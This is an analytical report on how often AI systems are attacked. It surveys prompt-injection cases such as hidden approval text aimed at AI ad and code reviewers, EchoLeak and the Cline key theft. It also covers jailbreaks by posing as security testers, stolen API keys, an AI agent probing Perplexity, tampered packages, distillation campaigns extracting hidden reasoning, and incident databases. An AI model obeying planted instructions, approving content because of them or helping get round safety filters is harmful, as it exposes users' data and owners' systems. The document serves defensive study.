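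The web searches could not have found this case, because the text was in a cloud service's reply to one customer's tool. They also don't cover emails, shared documents or the output of other software. An attacker targeting a particular company's agent would have good reason to use one of these private routes instead of waiting for the agent to visit a website.

### Attempts on working systems

In two cases from 2025 and 2026, the attackers clearly targeted a particular kind of AI system. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI checking the advertisement to approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts to do this. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of working, at least one would succeed about 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁴). The real chance would be lower, because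 a model that rejects one version will probably reject similar ones.

This looks much more like crime than most planted text does, because the page was a scam and the seller would gain if an automated reviewer accepted it. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in real use.

The second target was Cloudflare, which runs websites and customers' programs on its network and uses AI to check those programs for abuse. In March 2026, while investigating a surge of programs that used the network to relay other people's internet traffic, its researchers found a program containing thousands of lines of notices in several languages, telling any AI reviewer that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the discovery but does not say that the notices fooled the live system.

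Cloudflare then tested the idea on 100 programs it knew to be malicious or abusive, using seven models and 18,400 queries. Without notices, the models caught an average of 67 percent of the programs. Adding a small number of notices lowered the average to 53 percent, but filling a large part of the program with them raised it to 99 percent, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. The person who wrote thousands of lines may therefore have made detection more likely. Ordinary ways of hiding malicious code had a greater effect than the notices, and deleting all comments before the review would remove the notices.

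### Which attacks succeeded?

Researchers carried out most of the well-known successful attacks. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a person's email and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak information from those files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that a complete attack, including the loss of data, was possible in a widely used product, but not that a criminal ever carried one out.

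Researchers found similar flaws in other products in 2026. TechRadar reports that Salt Labs got Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account, to run code that arrived in an email. Manus warned the user only after it had run the code. Its makers have since fixed the flaw.

Check Point Research found a hidden channel through which one ChatGPT account could send instructions to an agent working for another account and collect the victim's email. The victim would have seen only a normal answer to an ordinary question. OpenAI closed the channel, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

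Attackers can also misdirect an agent without planting text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another browser extension could imitate a user's click to trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's email and calendar. The danger was greatest for users who had set the assistant to act without asking.

These flaws were all shown in live products, which puts them on the second rung of the ladder. Researchers gain a reputation by publishing successful attacks, but thieves have reason to hide theirs, and a victim of something like EchoLeak might never know it had happened.

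The clearest hijacking by an outside attacker involved Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. Its makers had used an AI agent to sort problem reports that anyone could post on the project's public page. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could use the text of a report to take over the agent and eventually expose the keys that Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

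Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and the misuse of its key. Khan said another person had found his demonstration and used it against Cline. If he was right, this case passed through all five steps and shows that a published demonstration can become a real attack within days. The damage was modest because OpenClaw is not itself malicious.

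Other attackers have put their instructions inside software instead of on a web page. In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to delete files and cloud data to an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. Amazon said that a mistake in the attacker's code kept the code from running and that no customers were affected. A month later, poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building software, instructed AI assistants on developers' computers to search for passwords and other secrets, and some did. But the malicious software was already running on those computers and could have searched them without AI.

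These cases may involve coding tools partly because such agents read text from strangers, can run commands and often have access to valuable keys, which lets a hijacked agent do a great deal of damage. Attacks on them also leave public traces. A strange new release of a popular program attracts attention within hours, while an assistant that leaks one email to an outsider may go unnoticed. Coding agents could therefore be overrepresented among known cases even if attackers hijack other kinds of agent just as often.

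### Jailbreaks

Jailbreak attempts are probably far more common than attempts to hijack someone else's agent, because the attacker needs only a chat window. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how common jailbreak attempts are, since only the companies can see the conversations.

Even a company with complete records would find it hard to count jailbreaks. Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations includes a jailbreak attempt, and that an automatic detector catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent conversations. Among ten million conversations, it would flag 900 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about 8 percent of the flags would be correct. People could review every flagged conversation, but they would still have to decide whether someone asking about poison was planning a murder, researching a novel or just bored. The total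 would also depend on whether the company counted people, attempts or successes, since one person who posts a working jailbreak on a forum can add thousands of successes.

Companies that make models and companies that deploy them in products have different reasons to care about manipulation. A model's provider writes the rules, so it sees every jailbreak as defeating a protection it meant to keep, even when the user only wants a rude poem. It may also have to answer for harm to people who never used the product. A shop that uses the same model as a customer assistant may see the rude poem as a minor embarrassment, but it would worry much more if a customer got the assistant to promise a refund. The shop might record only the refund case as an attack, while the provider might record both.

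Sometimes the user is a criminal. In October 2026, Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reported that attackers had got past several models' restrictions by claiming to be authorised security testers, and had used the models against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. That figure counts targets, not successful break-ins. The account comes from an investigation by one security company, Straiker, and nobody has independently verified it for all the targets.

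The jailbreak worked for only part of the operation, because the models reportedly refused some requests and the attackers then switched to attack code written in advance. Anthropic reportedly revoked the attackers' access. A bank that lost data would record a break-in and might never learn that a jailbreak was involved.

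## How often are AI models, and access to them, stolen or broken into?

An attacker can profit from an AI system without fooling the model by running it on someone else's account, breaking in through a flaw in the software around it, or asking it millions of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Companies reported cases of all three in 2025 and 2026. Apart from spam, some of the largest published numbers for deliberate abuse of AI systems come from campaigns to copy models in this last way, but people disagree about whether these campaigns are attacks.

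### Stolen keys

Most companies that build on a commercial model reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider issues a secret key and bills the key's owner for every request that carries it. Anyone who finds the key, for instance in code a programmer posted online by mistake, can run the model at the owner's expense or resell the access.

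The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024. It had watched intruders steal cloud credentials through an old flaw in a website, then check which AI services they could access with them. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, which is a worst-case estimate rather than an actual bill.

Microsoft confirmed a larger operation in a lawsuit that it made public in January 2025. It accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, then selling the access along with tools for getting past the safety filters. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Stealing the keys was ordinary crime, but getting past the filters was closer to a jailbreak, so any tally should count this operation in both categories.

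A well-documented attempt to break into Perplexity, an AI search company, failed in late 2026. In October, the attacker opened a handful of throwaway accounts there and set an AI agent to look for a way in. He wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models through one API. The agent probed quietly at first, then sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), which draws on Perplexity's own write-up.

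The agent used standard cloud-hacking methods. It tried to make Perplexity's servers request cloud credentials on its behalf, and it guessed the names of files that might contain secrets. Over 14 hours it made 3,681 failed lookups and opened no private file. It also switched among more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, which hide where traffic comes from. Perplexity said its permission checks and its checks on outgoing web addresses stopped every attempt.

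The attacker had left more than 10,000 files on his own server open to anyone, and Perplexity's staff used them to identify two other targets. At one company, the agent found a customer's login token that programmers had deleted from the current code but not from its history. The token still worked, and it gave the agent control of the customer's workspace and then some cloud credentials, though these didn't allow it to use Bedrock. At the other company, the agent got into a demonstration system and spent 15 hours gathering passwords and other secrets.

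NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that none of the three campaigns obtained the model access the attacker wanted. Perplexity warned the other two companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were still under way. It did not name them, so outsiders can't easily check that part of the story. Perplexity also cautioned that the agent's notes might exaggerate what the agent had achieved, and it thought the server was only one part of a larger operation.

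The Perplexity case was a real-world attempt. The other two companies seem to have had their ordinary computer systems compromised. In all three cases, the attacker was after AI but did not get any.

### Open servers and exploited software

Some owners leave their AI systems open to the internet. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. Nobody has shown that a criminal found it first, so this is a flaw in a live product rather than a known theft.

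Criminals have found open servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. Ray runs whatever code it receives, because its makers expected people to use it only on private networks. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers for months, and in November 2025 it described a new wave of attacks. The intruders mostly used the processors to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also read passwords and keys on some machines. By the second report, more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though attackers had not necessarily broken into most of them.

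CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws gives firmer evidence than a CVE alone, because CISA adds a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. CISA added another Langflow flaw in March 2026. The catalogue has well over a thousand entries, nearly all for ordinary products such as browsers, operating systems and network equipment.

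An entry confirms that someone exploited a flaw, but it does not give the number of victims or the attacker's purpose. Some attackers used the first Langflow flaw to add servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that floods other sites with traffic, and presumably did not care whether those servers ran AI software. The catalogue is also a poor record of exploited flaws in chatbots that run on a provider's own computers. CISA lists a flaw only if users can act on it, for example by installing an update, and a provider can fix its own chatbot without any action from users.

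### Tampered packages, models and add-ons

An attacker can also alter software that the victim chooses to install. The rogue versions of the coding tools Cline, Amazon Q and Nx reached people this way. In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to many providers' models, so the computer running it often holds the keys for all of them. The altered versions searched the computer for passwords and keys. They were online for only a few hours, but companies often install new versions automatically.

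Add-ons for AI agents have the same weakness. In September 2025, the security company Koi found one that let agents send email through the email service Postmark and secretly copied every message to an outside address. Postmark confirmed it had not made the add-on. In early 2026, Koi checked 2,857 add-ons for the agent OpenClaw and judged 341 of them, or 12 percent, malicious, but it traced nearly all of those to one campaign. A malicious add-on also does no harm until someone installs it.

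A model file can contain ordinary malware, because one common file format lets code run as soon as a program loads the model. ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two such files on Hugging Face in February 2025, though they looked more like tests than part of a working campaign. Such a file need not be poisoned in the sense that researchers use, since the model's parameters may be sound.

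### How copying a model works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a normal technique that AI companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It becomes model extraction when a competitor distills a model without its owner's consent.

The competitor first needs access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company would have to go through a reseller that runs many accounts under false names. The company then writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs, and sends thousands of variations. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest.

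In the simplest version, each training example consists of a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, which is a sequence of word fragments called tokens, y₁ to yₙ. The student has parameters ω and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts ω to make this sum as small as possible across all the examples:

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; ω)

The teacher's next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the student gives it 0.9. The student therefore learns to write what the teacher would have written. It does not receive the teacher's parameters, so this would not count as model extraction under Vassilev and colleagues' narrower definition.

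The teacher can also score several of the student's answers, and further training then makes the student more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts Anthropic traced to DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

The most valuable output is the teacher's reasoning, which the model writes before it answers. Providers usually hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI sends the full reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted form, and the program returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one method was to take the encrypted block from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to decrypt it. In early July 2026, independent researchers successfully used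 a similar method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The companies have since blocked it.

A copying campaign can be useful without being huge. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, relaying a Reuters investigation, describes a published 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train a large model made by Alibaba.

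### What the AI companies have reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |

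DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but its 150,000 exchanges are still about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai study. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. It found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts. It also traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched technical details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

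Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, according to TechInformed. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work.

According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI said on 30 September that it had seen 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and it wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It also didn't say how many of the prompts had worked, so these figures count only attempts.

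In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. In July, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

The US government endorsed the companies' main claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called this extraction the core of the six companies' development strategy.

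These accusers have a stake in the matter, since the AI companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. However, only a provider can see its own account records, and three providers have described similar behaviour, so it is reasonable to believe that large-scale copying took place. It is much less certain how much the copying helped, because the providers can count the answers they gave but can't see how they were used. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also driven their progress.

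Some later claims have weaker evidence. In October 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report depended on anonymous sources and that nobody had published logs or training data to support it. Two models may give similar answers only because they learned from similar material.

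Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their defences have improved. Anthropic estimated that new safeguards had cut the data copiers collected from it by 90 to 99 percent, but the same anonymous sources said that this had pushed the copiers towards OpenAI. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company's automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. Real copiers may find methods that these internal tests missed.

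Thieves could also skip these methods and steal a model's parameters directly. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes a warning from Google's Threat Intelligence Group that hackers have targeted companies' private models and source code. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets. Neither is a report of an outsider stealing a finished commercial model.

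### An attack or a breach of terms?

China's embassy in Washington told CNN that the American complaints were a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Chinese officials had been milder in talks with American officials in July. They described distillation as a common technique and said they were willing to act in cases of proven theft, according to Mediafax's summary of the Reuters investigation.

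The accusers' language is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both call the campaigns attacks or adversarial, but the rules they cite are their terms of service. The agencies call the activity "malicious" and say that the Chinese companies gained unauthorised access and so violated the American companies' terms of use. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins, since the same technique is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models.

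The *Van Buren* ruling showed that breaking a contract isn't necessarily hacking. A start-up that pays for an account in its own name and trains a competing product on the model's answers has probably only broken its contract. The Shanghai researchers, who published their method, are hard to describe as attackers.

The campaigns that Anthropic described are different because the companies allegedly used false identities to buy a service that Anthropic refuses to sell them. If they did, they gained access to an AI system they were not entitled to use, which counts as an attack under the definition used here. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI went further by trying to manipulate a model into revealing something OpenAI had hidden, much as a jailbreaker would. They used ordinary prompts and did not break any encryption.

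The copier often pays for the answers used in distillation, whereas the owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's use. If each of the 16 million answers from Claude was 2,000 tokens long and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens, Anthropic would have earned $480,000. Any loss to Anthropic was the advantage that a competitor gained, which no one has measured.

### Does it count if nobody fooled the model?

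Stolen keys, break-ins and copying arguably count as attacks on AI systems, because a company can lose control of its model, or be billed for a stranger's use of it, whether the thief used a gradient-based method or a stolen password. Attackers choose the easiest method, so leaving out the easy methods leaves out most of what they do. Some of the field's reference works take this view. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one taxonomy that lists ordinary software flaws, supply-chain compromise and model theft alongside adversarial examples and poisoning. The American agencies also matched much of the copying to techniques in MITRE's ATLAS, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

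The argument for leaving these incidents out is that security teams already know how to handle most of them. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, concluded that basic security measures still decide the outcome: strict permissions, checks on web addresses, and removing old secrets from code. None of these requires knowledge of machine learning. If a company heard that attacks on AI are common and bought a model hardened against altered images, the purchase would not prevent these incidents.

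That argument works well for stolen keys and open servers but poorly for distillation. A copier's individual requests can look like a customer's, and patching the server doesn't help. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, which are an ordinary security measure, but also limiting the depth of the model's reasoning, varying its answers, and quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. These measures can also hurt innocent customers, because one warning sign is an account that stays active day and night, unlike a human user, and a law-abiding company with a few busy AI agents would show the same pattern.

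In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the share of practitioners who described an attack triples when the count includes more kinds of attack. It is 3.6 percent for attacks specific to machine learning, 7.9 percent with data breaches added, and 10.8 percent with the other ordinary attacks added as well.

With copying campaigns, the unit matters even more than the definition.

| Case | Campaigns | Accounts | Requests |
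|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, disclosed February 2026 | 3 | about 24,000 | over 16 million |
| Gemini, disclosed February 2026 | 1 | not known | over 100,000 |
| OpenAI's models, July 2026 | at least 1 | 15,000 | 16,000 in the two busiest days |
| Perplexity, autumn 2026 | 1 | over 40 | about 70,000 in three bursts |

This table shows more than 16 million attacks on AI systems if each request counts as an attack, or about six if each campaign does. If only attempts to manipulate a model count, the Gemini and OpenAI campaigns qualify and the Perplexity case does not. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would have to be checked one by one, because some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning, but many asked for coding help that Claude would have given anyone.

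## What do public records show, and how much do they miss?

Public records of AI incidents have grown considerably since 2022, but confirmed attacks on AI systems seem to make up only a small part of them. Many entries are not attacks, and the records probably miss most attacks. The main records are MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the AI Incident Database, an OECD monitor, and the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Each collects something different, and none was designed to measure how often attacks happen.

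### What each record collects

ATLAS illustrates its list of attack techniques with case studies. MITRE decides which cases to accept, but outside contributors submit many of them. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase of work on the catalogue, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks. By August 2026, ATLAS had 57 case studies, according to EC-Council, a company that trains security staff.

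The AI Incident Database covers much more than security. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define AI incidents as "harm events" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database includes incidents that didn't require an attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a face-recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users submit reports, and editors review them by hand. As of March 2026, the database had 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to figures cited by Krawczyk and colleagues.

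Editors can add details such as whether someone intended the harm, but most entries record only basic facts like what happened, when, and who was harmed. The share of deliberate attacks is therefore unknown. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) matched 320 of the database's incidents to 47 AI companies and found that most public incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful or false output, rather than the technical flaws that security researchers study. Some of that output may have come from jailbreaks, but a model can also produce it without anyone trying to trick it.

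The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds cases for its AI Incidents Monitor by automatically searching news articles. It defines an incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, and it also tracks hazards, which could have led to harm. The monitor therefore misses attacks that nobody noticed.

MITRE also runs the CVE catalogue, on behalf of CISA. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. Several AI products now have entries, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, GitHub's coding assistant and the agent OpenClaw. But the entries do not separate attacks from research, so a count of CVEs would mix the two. EchoLeak has a CVE because researchers found a flaw, whereas Amazon's Q coding assistant has one because an attacker got destructive instructions into an official release.

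The AI Vulnerability Database, a smaller catalogue specifically for AI flaws, has not filled the gap. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities there, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports is about bias rather than an attack. It describes a language model whose judgement of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. Someone had pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022, so the report's date is a poor guide to when the problem arose.

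| Record | What an entry describes | Latest count | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A real attack or a researcher's exercise | 57 case studies, August 2026 | A minority in a recent run of 13 entries |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents, March 2026 | Unknown, because tags are incomplete |
| OECD monitor | Harm or a hazard in the news | No settled total | Unknown |
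| CVE | A flaw in a product | No separate total for AI | An entry alone does not show one |

### Real attacks and exercises in ATLAS

MITRE labels each case study in its ATLAS catalogue an "incident" or an "exercise". *ATLAS* (2026), the July edition of the catalogue's data, includes 13 consecutive case studies that MITRE added between 24 December 2025 and 31 March 2026. Five are incidents and eight are exercises.

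Two of the five incidents are not attacks on AI systems under the definition used here, because the attackers used AI to attack ordinary computers. SesameOp was malware that received commands through OpenAI's API, which the attacker used as a hidden messaging channel. LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state-backed group, used a language model to write the commands it ran on infected computers.

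Two more were attempts that apparently failed. One was Skynet, a malware prototype containing an instruction for any AI that inspected it to reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The instruction did not work when Check Point Research tried it on several models. The other was the attack on Amazon's Q assistant, where a mistake in the code kept the destructive instructions from running.

The fifth was the fake Postmark add-on for AI agents, which sent copies of users' emails to its maker. According to MITRE, the attacker first published harmless versions under Postmark's name, waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released the one that stole emails. This is the only confirmed compromise of an AI system among the 13 entries, and it didn't require fooling a model.

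Three of the 13 case studies describe real attempts to attack AI systems, and one of those attempts succeeded. The 13 are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for all 57 case studies, but they do suggest that the ATLAS total greatly overstates the number of real attacks. In September 2022, ATLAS had 15 case studies, and only one, Tay, looked like both a real attack and a type of attack that researchers study. The share of such cases may have grown since then, because Skynet and the Amazon case both involved planted instructions, but neither attack achieved its purpose.

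The eight exercises show what was possible. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF and got Anthropic's Claude to run a command that deletes a computer's files. Four of the eight targeted a single product, OpenClaw, and took place within ten days of each other in January and February 2026. That cluster probably reflects researchers' growing interest in a popular new agent, and it is poor evidence that criminals had suddenly begun attacking it.

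An exercise can also closely resemble a real incident. In one of the OpenClaw cases, a researcher published a poisoned add-on in a public registry, and 16 strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The add-on only contacted the researcher's server, which he used to warn people. MITRE reasonably calls this an exercise, but a thief could have reached the same 16 computers this way.

### What reports about agents leave out

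An agent may take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong, so a record of its final action may not explain the cause. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues used advice from 23 experts in universities and industry to work out what a report about an attack on an agent should contain. The experts advised on their own specialities and did not necessarily endorse the whole paper.

Pustozerova and colleagues open their paper with a chart comparing the OECD's total of AI incidents with three smaller groups: those involving agents, those with an official vulnerability entry such as a CVE, and those tagged as AI security. They say that language models and agents account for a large fraction of all AI incidents, and that a significant fraction of these are security-related.

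The chart is weak evidence for how common attacks are. The overall total comes from the OECD, but the three smaller groups rely on a separate list titled *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*. That title suggests the compiler was looking for security incidents, which would explain why many of the entries are about security. The two sources may also define an incident differently.

Elsewhere, Pustozerova and colleagues are more cautious. They write that there is a large research literature on attacks but "relatively few documented operational incidents", and that attackers mostly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampered software. They still want companies to prepare, because an attack on an agent with many permissions could do a lot of damage even if such attacks are rare.

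Existing templates for reporting attacks were designed for AI systems in general, and the paper finds no reporting standard for the security of agents. Suppose a company's invoice assistant pays $8,000 to a stranger. A basic report might record the payment and the invoice that prompted it. But the invoice would look normal if an email three weeks earlier had contained an instruction to remember new bank details. Investigators would need to see that email, a record of when the assistant saved the details, and whether an employee approved the payment.

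The paper proposes recording about 17 things, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Messages, the model's reasoning, and the source of outside data | Where a malicious instruction came from |
| Everything the agent read from or wrote to memory | Whether someone planted the instruction earlier |
| The autonomy the design allowed, and the autonomy the agent actually had | Whether a person could have stopped the action |
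| The tools available, the tools used, and each tool's inputs and replies | Whether a tool was malicious or the agent misused a good one |
| The agent's identity and permissions, and who delegated the task | On whose authority the agent acted |
| The agents involved and the messages between them | Whether one hijacked agent misled the others |

The difference between what a design allows and what happened matters in several of these. An assistant might have permission to use 30 tools but use only two in the attack. A company might require a human to approve payments, but investigators learn little from that rule if someone had switched it off.

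Logs containing all this would be large and full of personal data. Some of the proposed fields would be dangerous to store, such as the tokens an agent uses to log in to its tools, which a thief could reuse if they were still valid. Attackers might also tamper with the logs, or attack a rival to force it to disclose trade secrets in its report.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports replace free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover many reports. Otherwise, a report about a payment agent at a Portuguese insurer might identify the company without naming it. But broad categories hide details that other companies would need to protect themselves. Publishing only totals reduces the risk of identification but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could submit fake reports and compare the totals before and after to learn about a competitor's incident.

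### Why attacks go unseen

Better forms help only if someone notices an attack and reports it. Musser and colleagues gave three structural reasons why nobody could assess the size of the threat in 2022. Most information about AI flaws came from researchers, security companies and firms testing their own systems, so it was better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they were doing. Organisations also had no standard way to track their models and datasets, or the flaws in them, so nobody knew how many vulnerable systems were in use. Finally, many security teams lacked the machine learning knowledge needed to detect some attacks.

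A bank's fraud model, for instance, makes mistakes every day. If a criminal finds a way to make fraudulent payments look safe, each one the model misses will look like another mistake. The security team may see no cracked password or strange program, and the staff who maintain the model may just retrain it on the missed cases. That might even fix the weakness without anyone recognizing that the bank had been attacked.

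Companies may also have reasons not to look for flaws or report them. Several workshop participants thought AI flaws attract more publicity than ordinary ones, which discourages companies from disclosing them. Musser and colleagues warned that some organisations might prefer not to learn about flaws in their own systems, especially when there are no norms for what to do next. Companies that did observe an attack rarely told their suppliers, their users or other companies.

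Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 AI companies they studied (36 percent) still had no channel in 2025 for outsiders to report a security problem. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their reporting policies. Policies that addressed specific problems accepted reports of prompt injection 71 percent of the time but reports of jailbreaks only 27 percent of the time.

These policies affect what enters the public record. A researcher who sees criminals using a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it, or may be told that jailbreaks are out of scope. But if a company starts paying for reports of prompt injection, the number of known flaws will probably rise even if its product has become safer. Because the policies concern flaws, they don't show how often companies conceal attacks.

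Even a company that wanted to report an AI security incident had no established procedure for doing so, as far as Bieringer and colleagues knew in December 2024. It could send a flaw to the CVE programme, a harm to the AI Incident Database and an attacker's method to ATLAS, but it might decide that the incident didn't quite fit any of them.

### What makes the counts too high

Security vendors have an interest in showing that AI is under attack. When the security company Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its case study about an attack path against AI infrastructure, it promoted its own security platform on the same page. Trend Micro said that ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020, which made its contribution "both rare and highly impactful". The case study may well be sound, but vendors do much of the searching and publishing, and they have more reason to publicise a new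 kind of attack than a search that found nothing.

Summaries of public records can misreport demonstrations as attacks. EC-Council describes all 57 ATLAS case studies as "real-world", although MITRE labels many of them as exercises, so a reader might conclude that ATLAS documents 57 crimes. As evidence of the scale of attacks, Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a claim that an analysis of an ATLAS dataset "recorded 500 adversarial attacks". ATLAS has never had close to 500 case studies, so that number must count something else, such as techniques or test results.

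A simpler error is to count the same incident more than once. The AI Incident Database has about four reports for every incident, so counting reports as incidents gives a total about four times too high. The same event can also appear in several catalogues. The attack on Amazon's Q assistant has both an ATLAS case study and a CVE, so adding the totals from the two catalogues would count it twice.

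Counts can also rise because people put more work into recording cases. According to MITRE, ATLAS grew from 15 case studies in September 2022 to 33 in October 2025. By August 2026 it had 57, so it added 18 in about three years and then 24 in ten months. Attackers may have become more active in those ten months, but MITRE had also made it easier to submit cases, started publishing monthly updates, and created a faster process for investigating major events. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project behind these changes with more than 20 new case studies.

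The dates on the entries can also mislead, because MITRE adds some events much later than others. It added each of the five incidents in the run of 13 to ATLAS about five to seven months after the incident happened or came to light. It added all four OpenClaw exercises within two weeks, two of them within five days, but didn't add HiddenLayer's October 2024 PDF demonstration until January 2026. A graph by date added would show a surge in early 2026 that partly consisted of older events, while a graph by event date would make the most recent months look too quiet.

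### From a count to a rate

A made-up example shows how much disclosure can affect a count of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks on AI systems in a year, victims detect 20 percent of them, and 5 percent of the detected attacks become public. Public records would show 10 attacks. If companies published 10 percent of detected attacks the following year, the records would show 20, even if the number of attacks and the detection rate stayed the same.

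| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 200 | 200 |
| Share of detected attacks published | 5% | 10% |
| Public reports | 10 | 20 |

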